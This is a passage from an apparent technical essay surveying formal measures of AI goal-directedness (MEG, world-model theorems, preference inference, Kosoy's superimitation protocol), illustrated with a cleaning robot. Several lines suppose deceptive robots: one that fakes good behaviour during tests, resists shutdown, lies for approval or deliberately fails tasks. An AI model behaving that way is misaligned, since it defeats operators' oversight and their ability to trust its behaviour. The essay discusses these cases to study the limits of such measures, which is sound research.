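2. Work out what behaviour U predicts. Assuming perfect pursuit would be too strict, since a clumsy system can have a goal. So for each level of expected utility that any policy could reach, take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness is measured here by entropy, and choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.

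3. For one decision, these policies all have the same form. The probability of action d is proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, S]), where E[U | d, S] is the expected utility of that action. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the best action every time. A negative β describes a policy that tends to choose worse actions.

4. Find the β whose policy best predicts what the system really does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the system's actions, minus the same average for a random guess.

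With n possible actions and an observed policy π, this gives

MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)].

Suppose a robot has two actions, worth +1 and −1, and takes the better one 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the better action a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the robot's action is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing averages −1, so the robot scores about 0.53 bits. A more confident prediction would do worse. One that gave the better action a probability of 0.99 would beat random guessing by only about 0.32 bits, because it would give the worse action too little probability. A robot that always took the better action would score 1 bit, and one that acted at random would score 0.

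MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a nonzero constant, doesn't change the score. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. If nobody knows the utility function, they take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend only on whether the room is clean. This avoids the trivial utility function that fits any policy, as long as the utility functions in the class depend on outcomes and not on the system's own actions. An alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions, which is closer to Kosoy's approach.

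The score measures how far a goal explains a robot's behaviour, so it can't certify helpful intent by itself. A robot that takes the worse action 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because multiplying the utility function by −1 doesn't change the score. The sign of β shows whether the robot acts for or against the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who wants negative scores for such a robot can easily add the sign.

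These definitions need different things from the person using them:

| Definition | What someone has to supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Optimization Power* | A ranking of outcomes and a baseline | Bits of optimisation |
| *The ground of optimization* | A physical system and ways to disturb it | A target set and how robustly the system returns to it |
| *Universal Intelligence* | A reference computer and environments with rewards | One number for general ability |
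| Orseau and colleagues | Behaviour, and initial weights for mechanisms and goals | The probability that the system is an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Variables, marked mechanisms and data from interventions | Which variables are an agent's decisions and utilities |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Behaviour, access to the environment and a set of possible goals | How much better the best of those goals predicts than chance |

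### What MEG finds in a small world

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. A simulated agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards them. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. MEG adds up over a sequence of moves, so scores can be much larger than in the one-decision example. The experiments use natural logarithms, so one unit of MEG is about 1.44 bits.

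In one experiment, the agent made a fixed share of its moves at random and otherwise followed the best policy. With 10 per cent random moves, it scored 2.4 with respect to the environment's own reward and 26.1 with respect to the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find. With 50 per cent, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 70 per cent or more they were close to zero.

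The other experiment used only optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score fell overall because many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the true goal did.

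This second result is a problem for inferring a goal from behaviour, because the agent followed an optimal policy for the broad goal, yet the measure gave a narrower goal a higher score. Operators usually want something broad, such as any reasonably tidy room. A robot that always tidied the room in the same way would satisfy them, but it would appear to have the goal of producing that particular arrangement.

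The drop from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 with 10 per cent random moves is also surprisingly steep, probably because of how MEG models mistakes. Its imperfect policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while the agent in the experiment was as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system with a clear goal could therefore score poorly because its mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG assumes.

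The search for the best-fitting utility function isn't fully reliable either. With a one-square goal it averaged 34.3, when a perfect search should have at least matched the true reward's 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method guarantees only a lower bound, because the search can miss the best utility function. They also warn that the calculation may be impractical for large problems.

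### Applying it to the cleaning robot

Suppose that in its original trials the robot could either put dust in the bin or leave it, and that it used the bin 90 per cent of the time. Using the bin made the room clean, made it look clean and pleased the operators, while leaving the dust did none of these. The robot therefore scores 0.53 bits for each of the three objectives, and more trials of the same kind would only make that figure more precise.

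Suppose there is a third option, sweeping the dust under the rug, which makes the room look clean without cleaning it. One robot might put the dust in the bin 98 per cent of the time, sweep it under the rug 1 per cent and leave it 1 per cent. A second robot aims only to make the room look clean, so it might use the bin and the rug 49 per cent of the time each and leave the dust 2 per cent of the time.

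| Robot | Score for a clean room | Score for a clean-looking room |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly uses the bin | 1.42 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Uses the bin and the rug equally | 0.08 bits | 0.46 bits |

MEG now separates these two objectives clearly. But if the operators approve of whatever looks clean, it can't separate the goal of a clean-looking room from the goal of approval, because both get the same score. To separate them, the operators need a situation in which the robot could win approval another way, such as by lying about a room they won't visit.

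A theorem in the paper generalises this. If the robot's actions affect approval only through how the room looks, then the robot's score for the look of the room is at least as high as its score for approval. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because evidence of a distant goal will show up in the steps towards it. It also means that operators can't tell from a high score for a good result whether the robot wants that result for its own sake.

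A MEG score applies only to the situations in which the behaviour was collected. A robot that recognised the rug test and used the bin until the test ended would get the same scores as the first robot. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the sample, but leave this for future work.

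To score the robot on helping its operators, someone would also have to record whether the operators got what they wanted in each trial. The operators' ratings are only an indirect measure of that.

### Whether the goal is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples use the mouse from MacDermott and colleagues' explanation of MEG, which moves left or right to reach a piece of cheese. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They raise the same problem for a stone that can't move, and for a mouse beside a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes.

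MEG handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If all actions lead to the same utility, the only policy in the comparison set is the random one, so every mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but object that zero is also the highest possible score in that situation, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. Zero still seems the right result for a measure of evidence, since a mouse's movements give no evidence about its interest in cheese when they can't affect whether it gets any. But a score of zero doesn't prove that the mouse has no interest in cheese, as MacDermott and colleagues also warn.

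Their point about granularity is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals by swapping the cheese for bread, but can always split the remaining ones further by adding another condition. A robot that wants to help its operators and a robot that wants to help them until they can no longer switch it off may behave identically in every test the operators can run. A finite record of behaviour therefore doesn't determine the goal, which seriously limits measures that use only behaviour, but this doesn't show that there is no goal.

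"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also describes two mice that can see each other's choices. MEG treats everything except the system under study as a fixed environment, but here each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Methods from game theory can handle this, though the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The cleaning robot raises the same problem because its operators react to what it does and it may be able to predict their reactions.

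To test whether researchers could look for goals inside a system instead, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that a network doesn't encode its goal directly, because very different parameters can implement the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about agents, since a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't plan or pursue anything. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that their choice of classifier might explain the failure. It is also harder to interpret a network's parameters than its activity while it runs.

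Rajcic and Søgaard claim more in their title than these arguments support. Once people have fixed the variables, the environment and the set of candidate goals, everyone who calculates correctly will get the same MEG score. Speed also depends on a reference point, but people can state that point and agree on the number. The choice of candidate goals is more open to dispute, and a certificate would have to list it among its assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as tools if researchers make the assumptions prominent, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents.

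### Measurements on language models

MEG is difficult to apply to a language model because the obvious thing to measure is the model's text, which is its own action. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions, so researchers have tried other approaches.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how a policy probably came about. For one score, they take the probability of getting the policy by choosing a reward function at random and nearly maximising it, then divide that by the probability of getting it by choosing actions at random. Another version compares sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, with ordinary ones, on the reasoning that earning rare rewards requires planning further ahead.

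Researchers tried a rough equivalent on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with feedback on a single word fragment in each text, and others with feedback on every fragment. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity. It then correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems by how much feedback they had received, including some with feedback on ten fragments. This shows that a training method can leave a trace that carries over to new data, but not that the trace is a goal, since the copies differed in how much feedback they got and nobody checked that this gave them different aims.

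A system can score low on a task because it is incapable or because it isn't trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two. It estimates a model's relevant abilities in simpler settings, works out how well a model with those abilities could do on the full task, and compares this with how well the model actually does. Suppose a model looks up a shop's price correctly 95 per cent of the time and can always pick the lowest of four numbers. It should find the cheapest of four shops at least 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). If it checks only two shops and takes the cheaper, it will succeed at most about half the time, and the shortfall isn't due to lack of ability.

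This method answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's complaint, because it distinguishes being unable to reach a goal from not pursuing it. But the testers choose the goal and state it in the prompt, so they learn how fully the model uses its abilities on a task they set. A model whose only goal was their approval would also have strong reason to use its abilities fully.

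## Whether capable systems must contain parts that a theory can find

A finite record of behaviour fits many goals, so a certificate of helpful intent probably has to rely partly on inspecting the system's internals. That only works if the relevant parts exist and inspectors know what they look like. Some researchers hope to prove that any system that succeeds in enough different situations must contain certain parts, regardless of its design or training.

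The best-known early result of this kind is the Good Regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, so it always responds to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy itself as the model. This establishes much less than the claim people often attribute to the theorem, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.

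Suppose a robot's only job is to keep the light in a room steady, and it does this by keeping the shutters closed whatever the weather. Its policy is deterministic, so on this interpretation the robot is a model of the weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) calls for stronger results about the kinds of agent that evolution, training or any similar process will favour across a broad range of environments. Coherence theorems concern an agent's choices, but a selection theorem might also describe its internal design, including what sort of thing a goal is. AI researchers often define utility over states of the world, whereas human goals seem to concern latent variables in people's world-models, such as whether a friend is happy.

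In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes that this architecture has three parts. A world-model starts out uninformed and updates as observations come in, a planning module generates possible actions and uses the world-model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values determines which outcome the system prefers. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum amount of this structure a system must have, based on its size, how long it has run and how well it has performed. If capable systems had to contain a representation of values, inspectors would at least know that there was a goal to look for.

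The standard counterexample is a lookup table, like the one in the noughts-and-crosses program that never searches for a move. A table could reproduce the behaviour of any policy that performs well, without any planning or values. Altair suggests two ways to exclude such tables. The first is to limit the length of the system's description. According to *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, even the most efficiently encoded table keeps growing with the number of entries, so a program that calculates the answers eventually becomes shorter. The second is to add environments until the system meets a situation that the table doesn't cover.

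A limit on length that excludes lookup tables can still admit simple rules that aren't agents. In a maze without loops, the rule "keep to the left-hand wall" always leads to the exit. It is very short and works in mazes of any size, but it uses no map or plan. The environments therefore have to be varied enough that such rules fail, and the limit on length has to be loose enough to admit real agents.

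Altair wrote in 2024 that the problem was not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms were still undefined. Altair would find a disproof as interesting as a proof. The proposal also keeps the system separate from its environment, as AIXI does, and so postpones the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

### The world-model theorems

Researchers have made much more progress on the first of the three parts. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In 2025, with two colleagues at Google DeepMind, they studied an agent that stays in one environment but can pursue many goals.

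An agent needs less knowledge to pursue many goals than to adapt to changes. Suppose that whenever it rains, the doormat is wet. To plan for any goal in this house, a robot only has to predict how likely each combination of weather and wet or dry doormat is after each of its actions. It doesn't need to know whether rain wets the mat or a wet mat brings rain. But if someone spills a bucket of water on the mat, a robot that has cause and effect reversed will predict rain.

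The 2025 theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. These conditions rule out irreversible accidents, one of the main difficulties Kosoy raised for agents that learn.

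A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could achieve. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design, and doesn't require the agent's preferences to be consistent.

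Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Together these estimates make up a world-model. It becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals, though halving the error bound requires goals about four times as long.

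### Extracting one probability

Suppose the cleaning robot has to cross a raised sill to get from the hall to the kitchen, and each attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The operators don't know this figure, but they can work it out from the robot's choices.

1. They give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can flash its light and then cross the sill at most k times in 100 tries, or it can beep and then cross it more than k times in 100 tries.

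2. The robot's first action commits it to one of the two. After that it can't improve its chances, because every try is the same action in the same place and it can take as long as it likes to return to the hall. It therefore does best by choosing whichever result is more likely.

3. The operators repeat the question for every k from 0 to 100 and note only the first action. At k = 69, "more than 69" has a 54.9 per cent chance and "at most 69" has 45.1 per cent, so a perfectly competent robot beeps. At k = 70, "at most 70" has a 53.8 per cent chance, so the robot flashes its light.

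4. The choice switches at 70, and dividing by the 100 tries gives an estimate of 0.70.

Doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state produces the whole model.

The method works even for a fairly incompetent robot. A robot with a failure rate of 20 per cent can choose wrongly only where the two results are almost equally likely. In this example it must beep at every k up to 68 and flash at every k from 71, so the estimate will be between 0.69 and 0.71. With a failure rate of 50 per cent, the estimate will be between 0.68 and 0.72. The theorem's general bound is looser. The goal in this example has a depth of 201, with two steps for each try and one for the first action, and at that depth the bound allows an error of about 0.051 for a failure rate of 20 per cent.

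The extracted model can miss rare events. Suppose a fast pass by the shelf has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a vase, and someone replaces any vase that breaks. There is a 90 per cent chance of no breakages in 100 passes, so a competent robot will bet on "at most k" even when k is 0, and the operators will estimate the risk as zero. They would need goals involving about 700 passes to detect any risk from even a perfectly competent robot's choices. This seriously limits the model's use in safety proofs, where rare accidents may matter most.

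Agents that pursue only immediate results may not need a world-model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, nobody can extract any information about its environment's transition probabilities from its policy. The agent only has to choose the action most likely to work, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely that is.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

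A lookup table with a row for every goal and every history would also satisfy the definition of an agent, and the operators could extract the same probabilities from it. The theorem therefore shows that a general agent must contain certain information, but not that the information is stored in a separate part or that the agent plans with it. The result still gives some support to researchers who search inside neural networks. A network's policy depends on its internal activity, so the information must be somewhere in that activity, even if nobody knows how to read it.

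### Random choices and hidden states

In 2026 two papers removed the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent with a failure rate below one half can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random. The operators look for the k at which flashing becomes more likely than beeping. This method stops working at a failure rate of one half, because a robot that tosses a coin every time always has at least half the best possible chance of success. For the door sill and a failure rate of 20 per cent, the new bound allows an error of about 0.081.

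Cifuentes also found a simpler set of questions, in which each goal offers a choice between two sequences. A perfectly competent robot would choose to attempt ten successful crossings in a row over three failures in a row, but three failures over eleven successes. These two choices alone show that the chance of crossing the sill is between about 0.698 and 0.712.

The theorem holds when states are hidden, even for a robot that can't see anything, as long as its goals refer to the true state of the world. Such a robot can move at random until it happens to have made all 100 attempts, since there is no time limit. Its only real decision is the first one, and it can't choose well without knowing the odds. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

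If goals refer only to observations, the guarantee can disappear. A robot whose observations are always the same can be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind them. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies tests of this kind, where the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. An agent that does well on them must keep a memory that separates histories with different futures, but it need not make distinctions that the tests don't cover.

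A robot tested only on its camera images therefore needn't distinguish contented operators from politely disappointed ones who look the same on camera. A theorem guaranteeing that it does would need goals about contentment itself, and someone would have to check whether the robot had achieved them.

For environments the agent can fully observe, Nayebi also replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure. This helps explain why the 2025 experiment worked with agents that failed completely at some goals. The resulting model covers what tends to happen after each action, such as the chance of crossing the sill at high speed. It can't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion, such as whether a robot that just got stuck at low speed would have crossed at high speed.

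### How much one policy reveals

An agent that pursues a single goal needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out exactly how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing a policy that is optimal there. It assumes that the observer starts with no knowledge of the probabilities, that the policy is deterministic and responds only to the current state, and that the reward varies from state to state. With n states and m actions, the observer learns n × log₂ m bits.

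Suppose the robot's world has ten states and four actions, which allows 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible policies. If someone swaps the effects of two actions in one state, the optimal policy changes only by swapping those two actions in that state. By this symmetry, every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Seeing the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in 1,048,576, which is 20 bits of information. Describing the environment fully takes 360 independent probabilities, so a robot can do one job perfectly while its policy reveals almost nothing else about the house.

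The number of bits is the same for every reward function the theorem covers. The result does not yet extend to policies that are good but not optimal, use memory, or choose actions at random.

### Recovering the goal as well

In the theorems about agents with many goals, the policy takes a goal from the operators as an input, so it doesn't specify what the agent does without one. Suppose one robot wants to help its operators and another wants only their approval, but both are good at whatever task they receive. If they make the same choices, the procedure extracts the same world-model from both, so it can't distinguish them. If the second robot deliberately failed at some tasks, it might break the theorem's assumption about its failure rate, but that wouldn't reveal what it wanted.

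Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Their own procedure derives the environment from a policy and its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from an environment and a policy. A certificate of intent needs this last kind of inference, but it can fully determine the reward only if the observer knows the optimal policy in several environments.

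An observer has to know something about the environment to infer a robot's reward from its policy. The symmetry that Harwood and colleagues use implies that, to an observer who knows nothing about the environment, all 1,048,576 policies are equally likely to be optimal, whichever reward the robot maximises. If the observer's ignorance of the environment is independent of the reward, seeing the policy doesn't change the probability of any reward. Operators know far more than this about their own homes, but they may know much less about the effects of a highly capable system's actions.

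The two methods could in principle be combined. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, their procedure recovers those beliefs, even if they are false. Operators could first give the robot various goals to find out what it expects its actions to do. They could then watch it act without instructions and work out which goal would make its behaviour reasonable given those expectations. This could help them distinguish a robot that throws away papers because it expects them to be recycled into clean ones from a robot that wants the papers gone. But it wouldn't distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions, or expose a robot that behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

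## Whether the operators' wishes can be inferred from what they do

An inspector who could identify a robot's goal would still have to know what its operators want before judging whether the two match. Nobody expects to write those wishes down, so the obvious alternative is to infer them from the operators' actions, using inverse reinforcement learning. But people forget things, procrastinate and act on false beliefs, so the observer also has to work out which actions were mistakes.

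Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can determine which of an agent's actions were mistakes. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem.

### Three explanations of one operator

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner, which contains all the person's reasoning ability and biases, turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer has to recover p and R from π. To make this as easy as possible, the proof assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and knows exactly how the environment works.

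Suppose an operator washes every dirty cup they see. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this equally well:

| Explanation | Reward for washing | Reward for leaving it | How the planner chooses | What a robot serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Wash the cups |
| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Leave the cups dirty |
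| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Washes, whatever the reward | Anything at all |

The cup example generalises. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

The rational and anti-rational explanations make the same predictions in every environment, so watching someone in several environments can't show which is correct, although it can remove other ambiguities about their reward if they act optimally.

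The robot can't avoid the problem by hedging either. In the cup example, a robot that does the wrong thing gets −1 when it could have had +1, a shortfall of 2. If it tosses a coin each time, it averages 0 and falls short by 1 whether the operator likes clean cups or hates them. No policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which showed that whatever the robot does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

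### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right one

Results like this usually stop applying once the observer prefers simple explanations. Science would be impossible if every theory that fits the data deserved equal weight. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both, and ask whether the right pair is the simplest.

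Suppose the shortest description of the operator's policy takes 1,000 bits, and simple operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, take at most 10 bits.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying p to R. So no such pair can take fewer than 990 bits, or there would be a shorter description of the policy.

2. Anyone who has the policy can build the fixed-habit pair by adding "do this whatever the reward, and let the reward be zero". That takes about 1,010 bits, within 20 bits of the minimum. The same goes for a pair in which the operator gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, the same trick that gives every policy a utility function.

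3. Anyone who has the right pair can build its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of both parts. The two pairs therefore have almost the same complexity, and simplicity can't tell a wish from its opposite.

All this holds only for programming languages in which the simple operations are short to write. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest name, but they would first need to know which pair is right.

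Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to contain information that the policy doesn't, such as how far each choice fell short of what the person wanted. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify that bias for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People given a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

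This last part is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mostly that people have found the problem hard. But the minus-sign result doesn't depend on it. Even if the right pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple, and a robot would have almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

Asking the operators what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wishes are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these don't come from observation alone. A robot would need some of these assumptions too.

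### When the robot's model of people is wrong

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random and make serious ones less often, as MEG's imperfect policies do. This rules out the anti-rational operator. But it leads to badly wrong inferences about what someone wants when they make the same mistake every time.

Suppose an operator wants the kitchen window shut at night but always forgets to shut it. A robot assumes that people get this choice right 90 per cent of the time, and it sees the window left open on 20 nights out of 20. Under its model, this record is 9²⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹) times as likely if the operator wants the window open as if they want it shut. Even if the robot initially thought it a million times more likely that the operator wanted the window shut, it would end up almost certain that they wanted it open. Seeing the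 window open on more nights would make it more confident.

Now suppose the robot's model includes a one-in-twenty chance that a person leaves the window open every night regardless of what they want. The same record is then only about 3.3 times as likely if the operator wants the window open as if they don't, and the robot keeps its original view. A modest difference in the model of human error has changed the robot's conclusion, although the operator is the same in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which a wrong model of human rewards led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

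Some researchers build particular biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the person's preferences. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising, starts with noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit systematic errors. One could also treat biases as a sensible use of limited brainpower in the environment where people evolved, but this wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. Each method restricts the possible planners, so its results depend on how accurate that restriction is.

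If a certificate relies on a theorem about inferring wishes, the theorem must therefore include assumptions about people as well as about the AI system. The question is whether any short, general assumption would be enough.

### Kosoy's way round

Kosoy thinks a theory of agents would let an AI system infer its operators' wishes from what they do. Under her proposed protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, the system would find its operators in the world, infer their utility function and act on it. She first called the protocol PreDCA and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as someone else but doing it significantly better. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she presents the protocol as informal and fairly speculative, and is more confident that a theory of agents is needed than that it can be used this way.

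The protocol defines what a proof would have to show. An AI system is aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, judged by the user's beliefs. The system doesn't need to start with better beliefs than the user's, because if it starts with the same beliefs and then sees more evidence, it will reach better conclusions. Judged by the user's beliefs, it is also the rational system to choose.

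An agent like AIXI describes everything in terms of its own observations and actions, so it can't apply this definition. A robot's utility function would be about its camera images, and an operator's would be about what the operator sees. The two couldn't have the same goal because they would have no common set of outcomes. Kosoy and Appel set out to provide such a set in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021).

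#### Hypotheses about what the universe computes

The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with an agent too small to hold an exact model of the world. The agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected value across the set. Suppose a robot knows only that the chance of a slippery floor is between 10 and 40 per cent. Polishing is worth 10 if the floor is dry and −20 if it is slippery, so its expected value is between −2 and 7. Sweeping is worth 2 either way. The robot sweeps, because the worst-case expected value is 2 for sweeping and −2 for polishing.

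The "physicalist" part replaces observations with computations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) explains this most clearly. Let Γ be the set of possible ways to assign an answer to every computation under consideration. One member of Γ might give 63 for 7 × 9 and another might give 42. For a given history of the physical universe, let α be the subset of Γ compatible with that history. If every member of α gives 63, something in the universe depends on the result, and the universe runs the computation. Perhaps someone typed 7 × 9 into a calculator, or laid out 63 tiles in a 7-by-9 grid. If α contains members that give 16 and 42, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, and the computation doesn't run anywhere.

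A person's reaction to a situation is also a computation, although an enormous one. If an operator's response to finding the cat in a cupboard is the same in every member of α, then the universe contains the operator having that experience.

To apply this to physics, Kosoy and Appel define a function called the bridge transform, which takes joint beliefs about physics and mathematics and returns beliefs about which programs run. Roughly, a program counts as running if the world would have looked different had the program given a different output. The theory needs sets of probability distributions because, with a single distribution, this test breaks down and implies that more or less every program is always running.

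Every physicalist agent can then have a utility function over the same things, namely which computations run and what their results are. This makes "the robot and the operator have the same goal" an ordinary mathematical statement. Physicalist agents also avoid a problem with AIXI-like agents, which give too much weight to the hypothesis that covering their camera with a towel will change the laws of physics. An AIXI-like agent describes the world in terms of pixels, so "if every pixel is black" is a very short condition. A physicalist agent would have to describe the towel and the camera in terms of fundamental physics, which makes the hypothesis long and therefore unlikely.

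#### The steps of the protocol

The AI system begins with many hypotheses about the universe and works through the following steps for each.

1. It uses the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs.

2. It scores each program for agency, to find out which of them are agents.

3. It looks for its precursors. An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. An engineer who could have left the computer switched off would qualify.

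4. It picks out the user. In the 2023 version, it looks for the agent with which it had the tightest causal loop early in its history. Imagine the AI waking up in a room with its user, who reads everything it writes while it watches them through a camera. One way to measure such a connection is to suppose that one agent acted at random and ask how much the other's observations would reveal about the action. If a hypothesis contains no user, or more than one, the AI discards it.

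5. It infers the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, valuing the results under each hypothesis as the user in that hypothesis would. In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain over the policy.

The AI infers the user's wishes only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change them into someone easier to please. Because the user is a program, the AI can in principle work out what they would do in situations that never arose, and draw on that as well as what they did.

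Kosoy's formulas for agency and utility use the following notation. G is the program under examination, G* is the policy it follows, and ⌈G⌉ is the boundary across which its inputs and outputs pass. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility that would result if policy π were operating inside that boundary, and ξ is a probability distribution over policies. Her measure of how well G serves a utility function U is

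g(G | U) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ}[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)].

This is Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, applied to policies instead of outcomes. The less likely a random policy is to do as well as G's own, the higher the score. The score is in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

The probability that G has utility function U is then given by

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{π∼ξ}[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)],

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. A utility function gains weight for being simple and for being one that few other policies would serve as well. The agency of G with respect to U is g(G | U) − K(U), so each extra bit of agency doubles the weight of that utility function. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, this doesn't require anyone to supply the reward.

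### Does this answer Armstrong and Mindermann?

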